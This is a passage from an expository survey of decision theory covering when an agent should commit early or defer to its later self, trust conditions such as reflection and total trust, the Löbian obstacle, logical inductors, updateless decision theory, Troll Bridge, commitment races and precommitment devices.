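where E averages over the states and max picks the best action. On the left, one action has to serve for every state, while on the right the agent picks a separate action for each. In every state, the best action is worth at least as much as any particular action a. The right side is therefore at least as high as the average of a, and this holds for every a, including the one with the highest average. The two sides are equal if the information wouldn't change the choice, as when rail is worth 9.

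The company could also earn 8 with a plan written today: use the north road if it is open and the south road otherwise. As long as the plan doesn't affect which state occurs, a table that lists a response to every state does exactly as well as deciding later. If predictors react to the plan, the table can do better. An agent with unlimited computation would therefore have no reason to leave any choice open, but a bounded agent does because it can't write the whole table.

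### What an agent cannot plan for

Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent can write down a response to it in advance, and unplanned if the agent can't or didn't. Coin tosses and road reports are plannable, but the results of the agent's own thinking mostly aren't. An agent filling in one row of its table may have to estimate how useful making a sandwich is when it is in the kitchen but not hungry, or how much its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. The agent would have written a different entry if an estimate had come out differently, so it reacts to its estimates much as it reacts to observations, even though no row of the table covers them.

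The agent could try to add rows for the results of its thinking. But if the agent with ten steps and 1,023 decision points also arrives at one of ten possible estimates before each action, it has about 5.4 trillion decision points. It needs further estimates to fill in the new rows, such as how its action in the situation where it estimates an effect of 0.03 would influence its results in the situation where it estimates −0.02. These estimates are also results of thinking, and the larger table has no rows for them either.

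*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the same problem for logical inductors. As an inductor computes, its beliefs change in ways that its empirical observations don't explain, so a full policy would have to give an action for every complete set of beliefs it might reach. But at any time the inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities is far longer than any of those statements, so the inductor has no probability for it. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat that adds rules for these long statements, but say several more problems remain.

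An agent can also think for a while, commit to a policy and ignore anything it works out later, but it then has to decide how long to think before committing.

### When deferring wins

Without a complete table, the early self can either fix an action now or leave the choice to a later self that has thought for longer. Let U_now(a) be the early self's estimate of what action a is worth, and U_later(a) the estimate that the later self will have. The later self takes the action with the highest U_later, so by the same argument as before,

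E_now[max U_later(a)] ≥ max E_now[U_later(a)]

Suppose the early self expects the later estimate of each action to be, on average, at least as high as its own. Then the right side is at least max U_now(a), the value of choosing now. Diffractor argues that logical inductors come to accept this reasoning for small sets of actions, and so prefer to think longer before deciding.

But the left side measures what the later self will think its choice is worth, and the later self may be wrong. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes an agent that expects its later self to work out whether a statement is true, then reject it if it is true and believe it if it is false. If the early self gives the statement probability ½, it also expects the later probability to be ½ on average. Yet in the delivery problem, this later self would be certain of earning 8 and send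 the truck up the closed road every time. So even when its estimates match the later ones on average, the early self should defer only if it expects the later self to judge the options at least as well as it does now.

Deferring can still be better if the later self sometimes makes mistakes. If it picks the wrong road with probability e, deferring earns 8 · (1 − e) on average, while committing to rail earns 5, so deferring is better when e is below 3/8, or 37.5%. With an error rate of 20%, deferring earns 6.4. A later self that knows how unreliable it is can also fall back on rail, unless the last train has left.

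Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, therefore separate options that are about to expire from those that will stay open. For the options that stay open, they compare the gain from choosing with better information against the loss from delay. If the gain is at least as large, the agent can ignore those options for now and choose between waiting and the expiring options. Suppose the last train leaves before the road report arrives, and waiting for the report lowers the payoff by 2. Knowing which road is open raises the value of sending a truck by 4, to 8, which more than makes up for the delay. The company then only has to compare taking the train, worth 5, with waiting, worth 8 − 2 = 6.

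Leaving choices for later can also make learning easier. Liu and colleagues trained artificial agents to order stock from a cheap supplier, which closed before a new demand forecast came out, and a more expensive one, which stayed open. Agents that could use the expensive supplier only after the forecast did better in tests than agents without this restriction. A surcharge on late orders made some early orders from the expensive supplier worthwhile. With a surcharge of 1 per unit, ruling out those orders reduced the best achievable result by 2.6 on a set of test states, yet the restricted agents still earned 209.9 more over full runs. The benefit of having fewer options to learn about outweighed the loss from the missed orders. At higher surcharges, the restricted agents did worse than the others.

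The condition for deferring fails if the later self will predictably err. Someone who knows they will be drunk by midnight and will then feel fit to drive should give away their car keys at eight. The condition can also fail if an observer responds to commitments made now but can't foresee later choices. Suppose a customer will pay the company 4 extra for a binding promise today to use the railway. Committing is then worth 9, and deferring is worth at most 8, however good the later self's judgement. If the customer could predict the later choice and paid for that instead, the company could defer without losing the 4.

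### Treating the later self as an expert

Philosophers have studied what it takes to trust another person's judgement, and much of their work also applies to one's own later judgement. The best-known standard is the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, write it for any expert as

π(X | P = ρ) = ρ(X)

Suppose an agent treats its later self as an expert, so that it would adopt the later self's probabilities on learning them, whatever they turned out to be. If it learned that its later self would give rain a probability of 0.8, it would give rain 0.8 now. Such an agent should leave every decision to its later self, because it would make the same choice if it knew the later probabilities.

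Reflection isn't a general requirement of rationality, since the person who will be drunk at midnight shouldn't adopt their midnight beliefs about driving. Dorst and colleagues object that it is also too strict for many good experts. Suppose that when the north road is open, the later self will be 90% confident that it is, and when the south road is open, 80% confident that it is. If the early self learned that the later self was 90% confident in the north road, it would be certain that the road was open, because the later self has that confidence only when it is. The early self would not adopt the 90%, so reflection fails. It should still let the later self choose. The later self will value the north road at 7.2 when that road is open, and the south road at 6.4 when that one is. Both are better than rail, so it will always pick the open road and earn 8.

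This later self is what Dorst and colleagues call modest, meaning that it isn't certain what its own probabilities are. Otherwise it could draw the same conclusion from them as the early self. A bounded agent will usually be modest, because it can't fully inspect its own reasoning. Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker condition, total trust:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

If the agent learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity X is at least t, its own estimate should be at least t as well. It can be proved that an agent meets this condition for every X and every t exactly when, for every possible decision, it would rather let the expert decide than decide alone.

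Few later selves will deserve that much trust, but the agent may only need to hand over certain decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ticket that costs x dollars and pays 1 dollar if it rains. The agent's probability of rain is 0.5, while the expert's is 0.6 whenever it will rain and 0.4 whenever it won't. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expert buys exactly when it will rain. At any other price, the expert makes the same choice the agent would have made alone, so the agent never loses by deferring on these bets. They can still disagree about some of them. If the agent learned that the expert's probability was 0.6, it would be certain of rain and want to buy at 90 cents, while the expert would refuse.

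Herrmann and colleagues also consider experts whose values differ from the agent's. They prove that an agent should hand over every decision to an expert only if learning the expert's beliefs and values would lead the agent to agree with the expert's preferences. A later self with changed tastes rarely meets that standard, but the early self could still trust it with decisions that those tastes don't affect.

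A better judge can sometimes benefit from the views of a worse one. In an example from *Local Trust*, a person hears a forecast of 75% from someone clearly better at predicting the weather, combines it with their own estimate, and settles on 70%. They would rather use the forecaster's probability than their original one, but the combination is better than either. If the later self may forget what the early self knew, a note with the early estimate and the reasons for it could help in the same way.

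### Agents that require proof

Some theorists have asked for more than an expectation that the later self will judge well. For example, an agent might take only actions that it has proved safe in a theory T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and want its later self to do the same. To approve this without checking every future action, it must prove in T that any action provably safe in T is in fact safe.

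Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving that T's safety proofs can be trusted. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) states the theorem as follows: if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. An agent that could prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including deadly ones.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Suppose T proves that if T proves φ, then φ is true. If we add "φ is false" to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem the enlarged theory is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

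In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described how this affects an agent that has to approve its successors, a problem now known as the Löbian obstacle. The agent can trust a later self that uses a suitably weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But if every self demands a weaker successor, later selves will eventually be too weak to do anything useful.

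*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses the obstacle alongside older limits from computability theory, such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will behave in some specified way. These limits rule out a check that works for every possible successor, but an agent may still be able to check a successor that it designed to be easy to check.

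An agent needs grounds for trusting its later selves. Suppose it has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it leaves the button for tomorrow's self, expecting that self to press it. Tomorrow's self reasons in the same way, so the agent never presses the button. The condition for deferring seems to hold every day, because the agent thinks waiting is as good as pressing. If delay made the outcome even slightly worse, it would press at once. Other people can also exploit unconditional trust. *Fixed-Point Theorems* warns that someone could construct a dangerous claim that becomes true if the agent endorses it, and that an agent that trusts its own verification would then have to endorse it.

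### Probabilities in place of proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Logical inductors are an example of self-trust without proof. An inductor works like a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a true statement pays 1 dollar and the prices serve as probabilities. It sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If today's prices were predictably lower than later ones, a trader could keep buying now and selling later, so the inductor learns to close such gaps.

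*Logical Induction* (2016) contains a theorem about how far an inductor trusts its later beliefs. Roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above p, it would give φ at least about p now. This rules out the insane later self from the delivery problem, at least in the long run.

The formula can't hold exactly, because of statements like the liar paradox. Let φ be the statement "my later self will give φ a probability below p". If the present self learned that the later probability would be above p, it would know that φ was false and give φ a probability near 0. The theorem avoids this problem by blurring the threshold. A later probability just above p counts only a little, and one that is above p by some margin counts in full. An inductor's probability for a statement like φ settles close to p, so these cases have almost no weight.

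*A Formal Approach* states that its guarantees hold only in the limit or after an unspecified and possibly very long time, so an agent that must decide on a particular day can't rely on them. It also notes that the known algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. The theorem shows that an agent can trust its later beliefs without contradiction, but a real agent still needs other evidence that its later judgement will be good, such as a record of how its past judgements turned out.

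### Agents that would leave themselves alone

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not trust its later choices. In Demski and colleagues' definition, an earlier self trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify that later self, given the opportunity. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time, so the property repeats like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that finding tiling results mostly means finding conditions for trust.

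UDT 1.1 tiles almost trivially if the world is fair, as Demski and colleagues assume, meaning that the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. For every policy that includes a self-modification, there is then an equally good policy that behaves the same without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent picks all of its actions in one calculation, so no self ever has to trust another. They want a theory of trust that satisfies the Vingean principle, which requires it to cover later selves whose actions the early self can't predict.

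UDT 1.0 is a more realistic test because it works out each action separately, but it sometimes has a reason to change itself. Demski and colleagues give an example much like the 10-or-20 case, in which an agent presses a red or a green button twice. It knows which press it is making, but forgets the first before making the second. Pressing green twice earns 10 dollars, pressing red twice earns 5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. An agent that thinks the other press will probably be red may press red. If it could press green now and also modify itself to press green the second time, it would expect 10 dollars, so it would want to make that change.

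Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 tiles under assumptions that exclude such cases. In a fair world, an action that also rewrites one later response is worth the same as the action alone, given that the later self would respond that way anyway. So it can't be worth more than the best combination of an action now and a response later. If the early self also expects its later self to choose the response in that combination, and expects the result to be worth as much as the combination looks now, then rewriting gains nothing. The early self only has to know what procedure its later self will use, not which action it will take.

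They criticise the last assumption themselves, comparing it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The early self must estimate the action's value as well as if it could predict the action, though it needn't predict it. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single response. *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement in which any action may disrupt the agent's computation. Neither theorem yet covers an agent that is uncertain about the results of its own computations, although Demski and colleagues conjecture that such a theorem is possible.

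### Whose beliefs should count

An agent that learns over time also has to decide which self's beliefs to use when it evaluates an action. Diffractor's algorithm, UDT1.01, uses the agent's present beliefs for ordinary effects on the future. An action can also affect earlier events or other branches if somebody predicted it. For these effects, the algorithm uses the beliefs of the latest self that could still have committed to the action and had not yet seen the effect.

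Suppose an agent hears about Omega's game on Monday, studies the coin on Tuesday and sees it land tails on Wednesday. Wednesday's self knows the coin didn't land heads, so it considers the payout on heads worth nothing. Monday's self would have left the decision to Tuesday's self, which would know more about the coin. The agent should use the beliefs of Tuesday's self, because that was the last self that could commit while it still cared about both outcomes. It can't use beliefs that it will only form later. It can't rely on the self that sees heads either, because that self can't bind the agent on tails and its beliefs may be impossible to work out. For example, if Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin, there would be no fact about what the agent would believe if the digit were different.

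A variant of the game by Demski and colleagues shows how much studying the coin should matter. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega tosses it a few times before the toss that counts. After ten tails in a row, the probability of another tails is 11/12. Suppose that on heads, Omega considers only whether the agent would have paid on tails after seeing those same ten tosses. The expected value of paying is then 1/12 · 100 − 11/12 · 10, or about −0.83 dollars, so the agent should refuse. After nine tails in a row, paying would break even on average.

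Now suppose that on heads, the agent's chance of receiving the 100 dollars is the probability that it would pay, averaged over all the demonstrations it might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of what the demonstration showed. Diffractor's rule gives the right answer in both versions. In the first, the payout depends only on what the agent would do after this demonstration, so it should use Tuesday's beliefs. In the second, being willing to pay after ten tails also raises the agent's chance of receiving the money after other demonstrations, so it should use the beliefs of Monday's self, the latest one that didn't know which demonstration it would see.

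The algorithm adds these effects together, so others can outweigh an earlier self's wishes. The agent need not keep a promise that made sense when one life was at stake if the whole world turns out to be at stake, although it should still keep the promise if doing so would do little harm. Another term covers cases like the customer who pays for a promise, where the earlier self saw a benefit in committing that the later self would overlook.

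An agent can choose, for each plannable history, which procedures to run on its unplanned observations. Diffractor's main result is that, whatever mixture of procedures the agent uses, adding a little UDT1.01 improves the mixture at least as much as adding a little of any other procedure. The plan then only has to fix how the agent will decide, and the later self can choose the action using everything it has worked out by then. But the proof needs assumptions that Diffractor considered worryingly strong.

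The rule can also select a self with poor beliefs. If Omega's coin is a digit of π that the agent can calculate quickly, the latest self that didn't know the digit may have barely started thinking. Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's beliefs at that stage can be almost anything.

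## How early should an ignorant agent commit itself?

When Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, an agent that wants to be the kind that pays has to commit itself before it works out the digit. At that point it may not have worked out much else either, such as whether Omega is honest. An ordinary coin causes less trouble because thinking doesn't reveal how it will land, so the agent can think for as long as it likes before the toss.

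### Choosing a program early and running it late

Scott Garrabrant describes this as a delegation problem. If an agent is uncertain only about outside events, its first self reasons as well as any later self, so it can pick a simple policy for the later selves to follow without thinking. If the agent is also uncertain about the results of computations, its later selves will know more mathematics than the first. The first self can then only pick a program for them to run, without fully understanding what the program will do, so a weaker agent is directing a stronger one.

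Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a way to do this with a logical inductor. Let n be the number of steps the agent can run the inductor for, and let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as log n. The agent first runs the inductor for f(n) steps. Using these early beliefs, it estimates the expected utility of each program on a list and picks the best one:

best program = argmax E_early[U | the agent uses program p]

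It then runs the inductor for the full n steps, gives the resulting beliefs to the chosen program, and takes whatever action the program returns. A short program can respond to every set of beliefs the agent might reach. For example, one program takes the action that looks best according to the later beliefs, so the early self can still leave everything to the later one. Another pays Omega regardless of the later beliefs.

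The early self has very little time. If f(n) is log₂ n and n is a million, it gets about 20 steps, and n would have to be about a trillion for it to get 40. It may not have beliefs about statements that mention a number as large as n. It therefore estimates how well each program does on a typical problem of roughly this size, and the program can use the details of the actual problem later.

The list of programs has to grow slowly as n increases. Estimates contain errors, so the program with the highest estimate is often one that the early self has overestimated. If the list is short enough, traders in the inductor's market can find the overestimated programs near the top and profit by betting against them, which corrects the estimates. The agent also occasionally picks a program at random, to learn what happens when it uses programs it rates poorly.

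### Where an early choice helps

Suppose Omega's digit takes 1,000 steps to calculate. An early self that has had fewer steps to compute gives each result a probability of about one half, as it would for a coin, and picks a program that pays. The agent later learns the digit, but the program doesn't use it.

This works until n reaches a million with f(n) = √n, and until n reaches 2^1000 with f(n) = log₂ n. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay in more cases, but it leaves the choice to an earlier self with worse beliefs. Paying looks better only if that self gives the favourable result a probability above 1/11, and an inductor that has barely started might give it 5% for no good reason. Demski accepts the trade-off that an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously in order to pay when the digit is easy to compute.

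The method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem that *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes as a case where more computing power appears to hurt. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and the opaque one holds a million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The predictor has only g(n) computing steps, fewer than the agent's n. The agent can repeat the predictor's calculation, so it knows what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Taking both boxes brings 1,000 dollars more whatever the opaque box holds, so an agent that acts on its latest beliefs takes both. The predictor can't repeat the agent's calculation, but it can learn that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

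Policy selection avoids this if f(n) is much smaller than g(n). The early self then doesn't know the prediction, but the predictor has time to work out which program the early self will pick. If that program takes only the opaque box, the predictor fills it. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box, the early self can gain almost 50 dollars more on average by picking a program that takes one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise.

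An agent can also know too much from the start. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which is bad for the agent but better than never existing. An early self that doesn't know whether it exists will pick a program that plants them. But if the agent starts with axioms that imply its own existence, even the slowest f makes it choose its program too late.

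### Troll Bridge

Policy selection seems to fail on a problem devised by Sam Eisenstat, which *Troll Bridge* presents as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, which a troll will blow up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the version for policy selection, the bad reason is that the agent picked its program at random. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 5, and being blown up is worth 0. The agent should therefore cross whenever it didn't pick its program at random.

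Instead, it eventually refuses to cross. The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a theory that proves "if φ has a proof, then φ" also proves φ. Let φ be the statement "if I cross, I get 0".

1. Suppose the inductor has found a proof of φ by step f(n).
2. The early self then values crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so it judges a program that stays to be the best.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must have picked its program at random.
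4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
5. So if φ has a proof of this kind, φ is true.
6. The agent can go through steps 1 to 5 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove φ.

Once the inductor finds this proof, the agent crosses only when it picks a program at random. The troll blows up the bridge each time, so experience seems to confirm the proof. By then φ is true, but only because the agent believes it. A slower f doesn't help, because the early self will eventually have time to find the proof as long as f keeps growing. *Troll Bridge* describes a related agent that uses its latest beliefs to choose. It may cross safely and collect the reward for a long time, then find the proof and stop.

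The size of the loss hardly matters. In another version, crossing safely earns the agent 10 and an explosion loses it only a millionth of a unit, but it still refuses to cross because it is certain that the bridge would blow up. By contrast, an agent that learns only from rewards, without proving anything about itself, will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested considering an inductor in which a trader with 90% of the initial money trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if the inductor becomes certain of a statement as soon as it has a proof, this trader loses its money at once. He conceded that the argument might fail for an inductor that approaches certainty quickly but doesn't reach it immediately. Later, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he denied that an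 agent must refuse to cross once it has a proof that crossing is bad. On this view, what the agent expects to happen if it crosses need not follow from what it can prove. The agent can then cross, but it needs some other standard for judging which such expectations are reasonable.

### Why no cutoff is right for every problem

Even where policy selection works, it needs a suitable f, and the method doesn't determine which f to use. The early self must think long enough to have sensible beliefs, but not so long that it learns what it needed to ignore. Sometimes no cutoff meets both conditions. Suppose that Omega's digit takes 1,000 steps to calculate and recognising Omega as honest takes 10,000. An early self with 500 steps refuses because it doesn't trust Omega, and one with 20,000 refuses because it knows the digit. Long-run results don't help to choose between cutoffs, because many different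 functions eventually give sensible beliefs. Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" and thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that a principled way to choose f exists. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes policy selection as achieving a partial version of updatelessness, and questions whether an agent can achieve the full version.

Richard Ngo suggested adding a layer, in which the agent would run the inductor for only f(f(n)) steps and use those beliefs to decide how its beliefs at f(n) should choose the program. But if n is a trillion and f(n) = log₂ n, the self at f(n) has about 40 steps and the self in charge of it has about five. Martín Soto, who had tried several layers himself, answered that each extra layer protects the agent more against learning too much, but also gives power to a self that has thought even less.

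Soto argued that no general solution exists. An early self with chaotic beliefs has used too little information, and a self that already knows the digit has used too much. To stop at the right time, an agent would have to know which information it should use. It could only know this by thinking through all of the information, including what it wanted to ignore, or by being lucky in its starting beliefs.

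*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) considers letting the agent learn everything and then act only on the information it ought to use. If the procedure for sorting the information depends on everything the agent has learned, its choice can again vary with the digit. Otherwise, an earlier, more ignorant self has fixed the procedure. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it reacts to news as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide whether a later action should depend on a piece of information, and that no rule for making this decision is right for every set of beliefs the agent might have.

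This is a good argument against a universal rule, but it doesn't show how often an agent will have to make a painful choice. Suppose an agent knows that it will only ever need the digit to answer a question on a quiz show. It can plan to calculate the digit during the show, answer, and then forget it, without losing anything in its dealings with Omega. Agents rarely know this much about their future, but they may know something about what is usually safe to learn. Soto himself considers it very likely that almost all thinking is mostly safe, for reasons that depend on how agents happen to think and what they value.

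Demski would also rather rely on the particular case than on another layer, and he wants to follow human intuitions about what to ignore. He points out that an artificial agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that ignores too little may lose the benefits of cooperating with agents it can't communicate with.

A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed that an agent update on the results of computations but not on observations. Such an agent always has reason to think clearly, and it still pays Omega when an ordinary coin lands tails. It refuses when Omega uses a digit it can calculate, and it should also take both boxes when it can simulate the predictor. The reader accepted these losses, expecting such problems to be rare. Soto replied that other agents might exploit an agent that follows this rule, and that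 the boundary between computations and observations is unclear. For example, an agent that reads a digit of π from a calculator's screen has made an observation about a computation.

### Early beliefs about lizards

If an agent never updates, an absurd possibility can control its choices for its whole life. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates this with Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone who would have refused to pay Omega on Earth. Suppose an agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of one in a million, and otherwise the agent will meet Omega. Paying is worth about 45 dollars on average, so the agent refuses if the lizards offer more than about 45 million dollars. It keeps refusing even after decades on Earth without seeing one of these lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many kinds of worlds, but a broad prior will give some probability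 to many such creatures.

Demski considers a condition he calls eventual learning, in which the agent always acts as an updateless agent would with the beliefs it had at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. Suppose the agent uses its beliefs from a year ago. After more than a year on Earth, it no longer cares about the lizards. If Omega comes every week with a new coin, the agent pays whenever it loses, because its year-old beliefs don't include the result. But if Omega comes every week to collect on the same coin, the agent pays 52 times and then stops.

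From the starting point, paying forever is better, because each further week is worth another 45 dollars on average. An agent that knows it will stop paying therefore seems to have a reason to modify itself. Demski answers that this reason is only as good as the prior behind it. He considers someone who wants to build an artificial agent with humanity's own prior but has narrowed it down to two candidates. The agent should find out which one is right and use it, rather than spend its life making sacrifices for the one that turned out to be wrong. According to Demski, people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

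*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) likewise argues that, at the extremes, requiring consistency can conflict with learning, and uses updateless decision theory as its case study. Delayed updating makes learning possible, but the theory also doesn't specify how long the delay should be. Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that hypotheses could instead bargain over the policy, so that a world like the lizards', which demands a great deal from the others, gets little influence. Nobody has yet worked this out in detail.

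### Keeping a commitment but revising its basis

Sometimes an early self hasn't thought of a possibility at all. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, compare this to discovering a crucial rule halfway through a board game. They study it in a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. With payoffs of the kind they use, one driver's results are:

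| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | −½ | −1 |
| **Dare** | 0 | −10 |

Alice plays Chicken against a driver who moves first but can predict how she will respond. He dares if she would swerve in response, which gives her −1, and swerves if she would dare whatever he does, which gives her 0. So Alice commits to daring. But some drivers are crazy and dare whatever they predict, and Alice gets −10 if both dare. If the prior probability of meeting a crazy driver is p, her expected payoff is −10p from always daring and −1 from swerving when the other driver dares. Always daring is better only if p is below 1/10.

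Suppose Alice hadn't thought of crazy drivers when she made her commitment, and the idea occurs to her only when she sees the other driver dare, which she had thought impossible. A closed-minded agent keeps its plan and crashes. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy drivers at the start, and follows the plan that is best under that revised prior. If Alice settles on ½, she swerves, because swerving is worth −1 and daring −5. If she settles on 1/20, she still dares. She remains updateless about the possibilities she has now thought of, because she doesn't treat the other driver's daring as evidence that he is crazy, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would.

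A sane driver can exploit this. If he foresees that Alice will settle on ½, he dares in order to give her the idea, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also stay safe from such exploitation. They consider an agent that refuses to revise its plan whenever revising would let someone exploit it, but with a revised prior of ½ that agent would accept an expected loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 1, so they prefer to risk exploitation.

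A reader commenting on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that an agent gives up value if it can revoke its commitments. The reply was that the agent loses nothing in expectation, judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. But Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if others can predict a fixed policy more easily and respond to it better. The proposal also leaves open what the revised prior should be. A popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses, but it doesn't directly limit the probability of the new one.

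*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that an agent immediately make one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and work out later what that requires. In the paper's hardest example, an agent must choose between two boxes. It sees a bomb in the left box, while taking the right box would only cover the room in glitter. Omega, a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases, puts the bomb there only if it predicts that the agent will take the right box on seeing it. Judged from the start, taking the left box saves hours of cleaning at a minute risk of death, so the committed agent takes it and dies. The general commitment settles when to commit, but what it requires still depends on whose beliefs determine what would have been good. If those are the agent's beliefs on the day it committed, they may be as poor as those of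 any other early self.

### Commitment races

Alice's opponent could predict her but couldn't bind himself. If both drivers can make commitments, each may want to commit first, because a driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other sees it in time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences therefore have an incentive to commit before they have thought properly. Who commits "first" depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that deduces that its opponent will dare is in the same position as one that has seen the opponent throw out the wheel. So an agent may decide to commit before it reasons any further.

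Suppose both drivers decide at the same moment whether to commit to daring. If only one commits, the other sees it and swerves. If neither commits, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each gets −½ on average. The payoffs are the same as in the table above, with "wait" in place of "swerve" and "commit" in place of "dare". Being able to commit has only moved the game of chicken to an earlier time, when the drivers know less.

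If a driver thinks the other will commit with probability c, committing is worth −10c and waiting is worth

−c − ½ · (1 − c) = −½ − ½c

Committing is better if c, the chance that the other driver commits, is below 1/19, or about 5%. Suppose each driver starts out thinking that c is 3%. Committing then looks worth −0.3 and waiting about −0.52, so both commit, and both get −10. Both calculated correctly, but a little more thought would have shown each that the other was doing the same calculation. If each driver committed with a probability of exactly 1/19, and both knew it, they would crash on average once in 361 games and get about −0.53 each per game, hardly worse than tossing a coin. Nearly all the harm in this game therefore comes from drivers committing on the basis of poor beliefs.

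Kokotajlo worries about artificial agents that could make such commitments just by changing their own code. Two of them might commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently, and so be forced into a war when they meet years later.

Yudkowsky replied that only agents who act foolishly when they face a committed opponent get into such races. Suppose two agents have to divide 10 dollars, and one commits to accepting no less than 6. The other, who considers 5 fair, can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so it gains nothing by committing, however early it does so. The second gets about 3.33, and about 1.67 is lost. The same policy limits the damage when two agents honestly disagree about what is fair. If each thinks it deserves 6 and the other 4, an agent facing a demand for 6 agrees about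 two times in three. On average they lose a third of the money, instead of losing all of it by always refusing each other's demands.

Kokotajlo agreed that sensible agents would probably cope, but wasn't confident that the first advanced artificial agents would be sensible. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory.

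Agents might also avoid collisions by making their commitments conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, no unconditional commitment by a single player leads to mutual cooperation, but a commitment that depends on the other player's commitment can. In chicken, each driver could commit to tossing the coin if the other makes the same commitment. But the players have to reveal their commitment strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical. Each driver must also still choose between giving in and crashing if the other has committed unconditionally to daring.

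Kokotajlo later suggested that an agent could go on learning about the world in general but put off thinking about what hostile or exploitative agents might do until it had better judgement. The agent would have separate cutoffs for different subjects instead of a single cutoff for all thinking, so it wouldn't have to choose its policy using its earliest beliefs. But the subjects may be hard to keep apart. Soto points out that even thinking about the basic incentives in a game gives an agent some information about how the other players will behave.

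## How do precommitment devices work, and what do they cost?

The drivers in a commitment race bind themselves to influence each other, but people also bind themselves because they expect to make a later choice that they already disapprove of. A precommitment device removes some of the later self's options or attaches a penalty to them. In the standard example, from the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. If he begs for release, they must tie him tighter. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this story famous in the study of rational choice.

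Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) considers a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and gives each date a weight that depends on how far away it is. Unless the weight falls at a constant rate, the person will later abandon the plan that looks best today, even if everything turns out as expected. Someone who foresees this can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for changing course. They can also plan consistently, which means rejecting every plan that a later self would abandon and choosing the best of the rest. Strotz himself precommitted by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up the interest he could have earned by being paid sooner.

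### A task that looks worthwhile until tomorrow

Much of the later work uses a simple model called present bias. The agent counts what happens now in full and multiplies everything later by a number β between 0 and 1:

value = u₀ + β · (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

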